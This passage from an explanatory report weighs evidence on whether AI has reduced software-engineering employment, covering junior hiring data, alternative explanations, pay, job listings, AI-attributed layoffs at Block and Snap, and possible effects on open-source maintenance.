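| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and degrees together | −8.0 (not significant) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, partly because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as those in construction, have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity comes from periods before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. The stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall.

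To test whether over-hiring explained the decline, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked back to 2018. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations barely changed when the economists left out computer occupations (from 19.3 to 19.0 points in a larger sample) and fell to 16.6 when they left out technology companies.

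These results show that the problem extends well beyond software. They are much weaker evidence about why young software developers in particular lost ground. Software hiring peaked in 2022, not in mid-2020, so employers were only beginning to reverse their over-hiring of developers when ChatGPT appeared.

The tests for tax and outsourcing have the same problem. From 2022, US companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over several years instead of taking it all in the year they spent the money. The gap remains when technology companies and computer jobs are excluded, so the tax change can't account for all of it, but it could still have reduced software hiring. Similarly, the gap exists among workers who can't do their jobs remotely, such as bank tellers and receptionists, but software work is easy to send abroad, so outsourcing could have reduced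 software hiring too.

Researchers also disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job adverts and found that it accounted for much of the link. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires.

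Adjusting for education weakens the result most, cutting the gap by about half. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and the pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared. But AI may also be best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The economists therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. The ADP figures are therefore a poor guide to the whole economy, but they are more reliable for the industries that employ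 many software engineers.

SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. In Denmark, however, Humlum and Vestergaard found minimal effects on entry-level earnings and hours.

### Programmers of all ages

Junior hiring could fall whether the profession as a whole is growing or shrinking. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, measured overall employment using the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They defined "coders" as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 3.7% of US workers, or 5.8 million people. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards.

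Coder employment may have slowed because coders worked in industries that slowed down, so the two economists calculated how fast it would have grown if it had kept pace with other jobs in the same industries. For example, if half of all coders worked in banks, where other jobs grew by 2%, and half in software companies, where other jobs grew by 4%, coder employment would be expected to grow by 3%. If it stayed level instead, the 3-point gap would be specific to coding. In the actual data, coder employment was already falling behind by about 1 point a year before ChatGPT and fell behind by about 4 points a year afterward, a change of a little over 3 points.

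Over three years, that adds up to about 500,000 fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been (5.8 million × 0.97³ is about 5.3 million). Crane and Soto caution that this doesn't mean AI has put 500,000 people out of work, since many would have found other jobs, and cheaper software may create work elsewhere.

The method removes shocks that affect everyone in an industry, but not those specific to programmers. If a company had over-hired programmers more than other staff, its correction would look like an effect of AI. A response to the tax change would too, because the change raised the cost of developers in particular. Crane and Soto found a similar slowdown, 3 points a year, in industries with few coders, where the tax change probably mattered less. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether the tax change reduced companies' spending on research.

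Their estimate is also somewhat fragile. When they made the group of coding occupations a quarter smaller or larger, the slowdown usually remained but lost statistical significance in about half of the tests. A formal search for turning points gave June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, although the gap widened most from the middle of 2024. However, they found no consistent slowdown among workers with little exposure to AI, which supports the estimate.

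ADP Research, the payroll company's research arm, reported that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, which appears to conflict with the growth in the official household survey. The survey is the better guide to total programming jobs because it covers the whole economy and Crane and Soto's group includes more occupations than ADP's count. Chen and Stratton's finding of no significant change in engineering employment after companies adopt agents is also more consistent with slow growth than with collapse.

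### Pay

If employers wanted fewer engineers, they might also pay them less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI, and Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022. Advertised pay for software jobs was growing unevenly but trending upward at the end of 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed.

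Average pay is a weak test when companies hire fewer beginners, because it can rise without anyone getting a raise. If a company has ten junior engineers on $80,000 and ten senior ones on $160,000, the average is $120,000. If five juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises 11%, to about $133,000. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new recruits. Real pay grew somewhat more slowly for people of all ages who stayed in exposed jobs, while young recruits' starting pay showed no clear link with exposure. Both effects were small compared with the fall in jobs. But the records leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of many software engineers' pay, so any cuts to those would not appear in the data.

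### Are the jobs coming back?

Job listings respond faster than employment. US software listings have risen almost 15% since late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, while listings overall have fallen 7%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab figures that run to June 2026. Software listings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, but they had closed roughly a quarter of the gap since February 2025, when they were about 37% below.

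Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software listings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, and some of these were also senior roles. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) also reports that 69.3% of all software listings in the first quarter of 2026 were senior, so the 71% figure is weak evidence for press claims that companies now want only experts. If the two analyses classify jobs in the same way and listings grew by about 14% over the year, senior listings rose by about 14% and the rest by about 13%.

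The loss of entry-level jobs also began earlier than it seems. Only 4.5% of software listings in early 2026 were entry-level, but the entry-level share across all technology listings had fallen by just over one percentage point since 2019. The senior share grew by 9 points, almost entirely because the share of mid-level jobs shrank. Indeed defines mid-level jobs as typically requiring two to four years' experience, so graduates who find a first job may have fewer jobs to move up to.

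Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) compares the 15% rise in listings with a fall of nearly 20% in young developers' employment "from 2024", a figure it took from CNBC's account of Stanford's AI Index. The November 2025 paper gives the same figure for late 2022 to September 2025, so most of the fall came before listings began to recover. The article also says that young people's employment across AI-exposed fields "declined 16%". In the paper, 16% is the fall in exposed young workers' employment relative to that of less exposed young workers, after adjusting for changes at each company. Young workers' actual employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%.

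Companies may advertise more jobs than they fill, particularly now that AI makes adverts easy to write. The recovery may also have paused. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), published in November, describes demand for engineers as stalled, based mainly on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies. This is compatible with Indeed's figures, which end in June and include employers in every industry.

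Most of the evidence on how engineers' tasks have changed comes from job listings. In April 2026, more than 47% of software listings on Indeed mentioned AI, according to Fortune (2026). Employers evidently want engineers who can use it, but listings don't show how engineers spend their time, and some companies may mention AI only to look up to date.

### Block and the layoffs blamed on AI

In February 2026 Block, which makes Cash App and the Square payment system, announced it would lay off 4,000 people. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI was "enabling a new way of working" with "smaller and flatter teams", and pointed to improvements in models in late 2025.

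Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that AI was a convenient excuse in Block's case. The company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team, wrote that Block had "shoved AI down everyone's throats" but that she had seen very limited productivity gains. She resigned, turning down a 75% raise to stay. Other employees told reporters that Dorsey had misjudged what AI could do there.

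Takeda put the cut at 40% of the workforce, which would leave about 6,000 people, probably still more than before the pandemic. That fits over-hiring well but doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, since an overstaffed company might have cut 2,000 jobs without AI and 4,000 with it. Dorsey had an interest in presenting the cuts as modernisation, and Takeda could see only part of the company. Better evidence would be which jobs Block cut, whether the remaining engineers kept up its output, and whether it later rehired for the same work.

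Narayanan and Kapoor could apply the first of these tests to Snap, which laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, mainly cited AI. But 150 of the jobs were in the augmented reality division and covered many roles, whereas cuts caused by AI should have affected programmers throughout the company. An activist investor had also been demanding savings. In May, Intuit announced 3,000 job cuts along with deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, and some news outlets linked the two. Intuit's chief executive denied that AI had anything to do with the cuts.

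Surveys suggest that companies often exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. In one that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was received better than citing financial trouble. In another, of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI they had put to use. Workers laid off in anticipation of AI still lose their jobs, but if the forecast is wrong, the company must eventually hire again or do without their work.

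Companies rarely blame AI for layoffs in legal filings. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers that report mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the reports. Employers may prefer not to admit this to a regulator but may like to tell investors, so the true share of layoffs caused by AI probably lies between what the filings and the press releases suggest.

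Payroll records show that the change has been in hiring, and layoff figures would not reveal a hiring freeze. Layoffs require severance pay, hurt morale, and remove people who know how the company's systems work. If 15% of engineers leave each year, a company that hires nobody will have 39% fewer after three years without laying anyone off. It could do this to make room for AI without ever citing AI as the reason.

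### From payrolls to open source

Researchers have measured how much employers spend on open source, but not whether companies that hire fewer programmers also spend less time on it. If programmers kept spending the same share of their work on it, Crane and Soto's shortfall would mean about 9% less paid upkeep than otherwise. The loss may be smaller, because maintainers tend to be experienced and experienced engineers' jobs have held up, or larger, if managers under pressure cut work on shared software first. The layoffs at Tailwind Labs don't show which is more likely, because they followed a collapse in the company's sales.

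The effect on training is also an inference. Most maintainers have full-time jobs, so it is reasonable to expect that fewer junior jobs today will mean fewer maintainers later. But graduates without jobs may contribute more while they have the time, then stop when they find other work. Xu and colleagues found that newcomers still arrive in projects that adopt agents, but this doesn't resolve the question, because a weak job market would also affect the comparison projects.

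The best-supported link between the job market and open source is credentials, since contributors do more visible work before a job search and employers look at it. Nobody has shown that weak junior hiring is filling maintainers' queues with AI slop, and the timing suggests it isn't the main cause. Young developers' employment began falling in late 2022, but pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop were rare until the autumn of 2025, after coding agents had spread. A survey of the people who submitted those pull requests could show how many were looking for work.
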